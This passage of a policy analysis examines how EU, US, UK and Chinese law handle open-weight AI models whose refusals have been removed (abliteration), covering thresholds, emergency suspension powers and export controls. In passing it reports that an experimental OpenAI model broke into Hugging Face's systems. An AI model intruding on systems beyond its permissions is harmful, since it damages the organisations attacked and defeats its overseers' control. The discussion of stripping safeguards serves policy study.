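The test measures how much training someone has added. That is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new abilities, but it does not show whether a model has lost its safeguards. However, the guidelines call the threshold indicative, and the underlying criterion is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore decide that removing the refusals from a very capable model counts as such a change.

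This may not achieve much. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, and anyone who published an altered version of an ordinary model under an open licence would still get the exemption. The Commission would also have to find more than a thousand producers, many of whom use only a username.

### Hosts, users and foreign developers in the EU

A repository doesn't become the provider of the models other people upload. The EU regulates repositories mainly through the Digital Services Act, the law behind the Commission's investigation of Grok. The Act requires hosting services to handle reports of illegal content, but an uncensored text model usually isn't illegal in itself, so reporting one may not get it removed.

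The AI Act also exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. Someone who runs an abliterated model at home therefore has no duties under the Act, although other laws still apply to what they do with the model's answers.

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for EU customers as the provider. A European bank therefore could not avoid the rules by building its product on a model whose developer had excluded the EU.

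The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That works for a closed service but not for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 makes developers' cooperation voluntary and doesn't require a licence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models securely and instructions to prioritise enforcement against AI-enabled cybercrime.

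The enforcement part applies to users, whether they committed the crime with Claude or an abliterated Qwen model. But it depends on finding the criminal, which is harder if the model ran on their own computer.

The testing part gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer offers it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

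In the framework it completed in August, the administration asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for government review before release, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The developers most likely to be affected are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The framework does not cover open-weight models, whether American or Chinese, although review before release is most valuable for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

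The exemption is defensible for American open models weaker than GLM-5.3. Anyone can already get GLM-5.3, so a government review of a weaker model would delay a useful product and protect almost nobody. But the framework would also exempt the best hacking model in the world if Nvidia or another American company released it openly, even though open release is the main reason to test such a model first. A framework based only on ability would cover that model and still exempt most open models.

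The review is voluntary, but the closed companies are probably under pressure to take part. Executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. The government had shown in June that it could force Fable 5 offline.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on the plan in July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details how such a power could work.

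Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum found in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft's main duties were largely similar to those in recent state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

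The bill covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek V3 would have needed about 30 times as much training compute to qualify. Someone who only abliterates a qualifying model hasn't trained anything, so the bill's definition of a developer shouldn't cover them. Fine-tuning is less clear, because the bill's total includes the original training as well as any later training. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a very large model for an afternoon could arguably count as having trained one, though the sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that.

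Two of the bill's definitions suit open-weight models well. First, publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. So a developer that had tested its model only with filters would have to consider what happens without them before publishing the weights.

The other is the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people could get from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous new model by pointing to an earlier, slightly less dangerous one.

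The bill allows an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model if the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The penalty is up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

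The bill's section on the scope of an order names quantization, pruning (cutting out less important weights) and merging, so the drafters evidently had modified copies in mind. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the banned model's weights or outputs. A large American host would probably obey, so an order could make a banned model much less convenient to use. It would have very little effect on copies stored on home computers or on servers in countries that ignore American orders.

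The government might also not hear about the danger in time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary crossposted from the Canary Institute, points out that only the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. It also notes that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but a company that publishes weights may only learn about an attack from the news.

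Another weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The Canary commentary recommends reversing this, with good reason. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's improvement came from further training of the same base model, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing. If that continues, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, and a rising one will miss even more.

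The bill could also leave small companies that remove the refusals from someone else's model, such as abliteration.ai, free of both state and federal rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. It stops states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about these subjects, and it defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that produces a modified model. But the federal duties start at 10²⁶ operations, which a small company might not reach. States could still regulate how companies deploy AI systems, so they could probably require a host like abliteration.ai to filter requests.

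### Other American proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators hadn't published any text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

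The duty of care could matter more for open models than the power to block. A developer that publishes weights knows that people will remove the refusals within days, so it would struggle to argue that refusal training alone was a reasonable precaution. A court might expect it to filter the training data or test an abliterated version before release. This would depend on the final wording and on whether an American court could act against a developer in Beijing.

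Reuters reported that the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. A rule limited to the current leaders would miss an open model that reached the same ability six months later. The open model would not be among the most advanced by then, but it would be as dangerous as the closed model was when the rule covered it, and it would have no guard.

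Even people who want safety laws disagree about blocking powers. In October, Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill after it leaked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of a full discussion draft on 2 December. According to the outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.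 Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. That would avoid the gap in the FRONTIER Act but lead to different rules in different states. The announcement does not distinguish between open and closed models, and an emergency power over open ones would face the same difficulty with copies.

The Republican chairs of two House committees want to bar Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. In a report of 20 November, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they warn that American companies are adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good.

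This ban is one of the few proposals that would affect the use of models already downloaded, because contractors have reason to obey it. But it is meant to keep American organisations from depending on software from a rival country, and it wouldn't restrain ransomware gangs, which don't seek federal contracts. It could also deprive defenders of a useful tool, since Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate its break-in. An exception for investigating malicious code would be sensible.

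### Laws on images

Lawmakers have gone further with sexual images, where the harm is easier to define. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

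The law therefore applies to the person who posts the picture and the site that displays it. It works equally well whether the picture came from Grok, a Hugging Face Space or a model on a home computer. It doesn't cover the model itself, so a repository could remove every reported picture and keep hosting the tool that made them. The 48-hour limit is also long compared with how quickly a picture spreads around a school.

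In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison.

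This rule deals with copied models more directly than any other in the table. Anyone who has the file is breaking the law, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer is in Britain. The rule fits the adapted models that Internet Watch Foundation analysts found on a dark-web forum. Police still have to find the file, usually by seizing a computer, but they would no longer also need to find an illegal image.

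The offence is narrow because it applies to models "made or adapted" to generate child abuse images. A general image model that someone could misuse probably isn't covered until somebody adapts it for that purpose. A similar ban on uncensored text models would be much harder to justify because courts and security researchers use them, whereas a child abuse image generator has no lawful everyday use.

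Strict laws of this kind can also obstruct safety testing, because making an abuse image is a crime even for someone testing whether a model can make one. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has direct authority over the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through a website, app or programming interface.

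The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It therefore doesn't affect GLM-5.3 or its abliterated copies, which China couldn't recall anyway. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

Companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This gives officials a chance to object before publication. Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and a licensing system could make such a delay mandatory.

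How much the controls reduce misuse will depend on what officials check. If officials test whether a model is dangerous with its safeguards removed, the controls could do more about the next uncensored model than any American bill, since they bind the developer before release. If the controls mainly protect Chinese companies from foreign rivals, officials could easily license a dangerous model that contains no commercial secrets. The way the controls treat online access somewhat suggests this commercial aim, although it also makes sense for safety.

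### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter against a ban or similar limits, and much of the AI industry signed it. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days, according to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt. Anthropic did not sign. It said it also opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick accuses it in the headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

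The letter's central argument is that when many organisations can run and adapt a strong model, cloud companies, chipmakers and software developers all have to compete, which lowers prices and keeps the benefits of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The letter also argues that customers keep control of their data and don't depend on a single supplier.

Masnick also compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on, and expects one of them to become just as basic to the next generation of software. He argues that American restrictions wouldn't prevent this and would only ensure that developers built on Chinese models. He rejects the claim that Chinese companies "steal" from American ones through distillation, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised as a reason for sanctions. Masnick considers learning from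 another model's answers much like the way American companies learned from other people's books.

Sanctions could punish a developer without affecting its published files. They might lead American hosts to drop a model, which would matter for the largest models because few people can run them at home.

The strongest argument against restrictions is that they concentrate power. A few companies control the best closed models, and a government can give those companies orders, but nobody can suspend or weaken a model that thousands of people have already copied. The suspension of Fable 5 and Anthropic's quiet weakening of its answers make it easy to imagine a less scrupulous government or company using the same control against critics, rivals or whole countries.

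Open weights only partly protect against this. The owners of closed models keep their lead, and most people depend on hosts to run the largest open models. Publishing weights spreads power from a few companies to more companies, but much less to individuals. That is still valuable, because a customer who can switch hosts is much harder to coerce.

The best argument for restrictions is that publication is permanent, so the decision to publish is the last point at which anyone can prevent every form of misuse. The people harmed by a mistake also have no say in that decision. A government could leave nearly all open models alone and block the release of only those that, with their refusals removed, would give meaningful help with a mass-casualty weapon or let amateurs break into well-defended networks.

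Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, which is a reason to check their factual claims but doesn't show whether either argument is right.

The value of restricting an open model in one country depends largely on whether another country has already published a comparable one. Suppose an American company is about to release an open model that is four months behind the best Chinese one. Blocking it would not protect anyone from a skilled attacker, who would use the Chinese model, and it would deprive American developers and defenders of a tool they could have trusted more. If the American model were four months ahead, blocking it could give defenders up to four months to prepare. A restriction by one country is therefore most useful when it covers only models that would set a new record for a dangerous ability. Washington's August framework would exempt those models if an American company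 published them openly.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the Chinese government, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. If the United States and China each agreed to test record-setting models before anyone published the weights, neither would have to worry about losing the market to the other by being cautious. Such an agreement would not cover developers in other countries, and it would do nothing about GLM-5.3.
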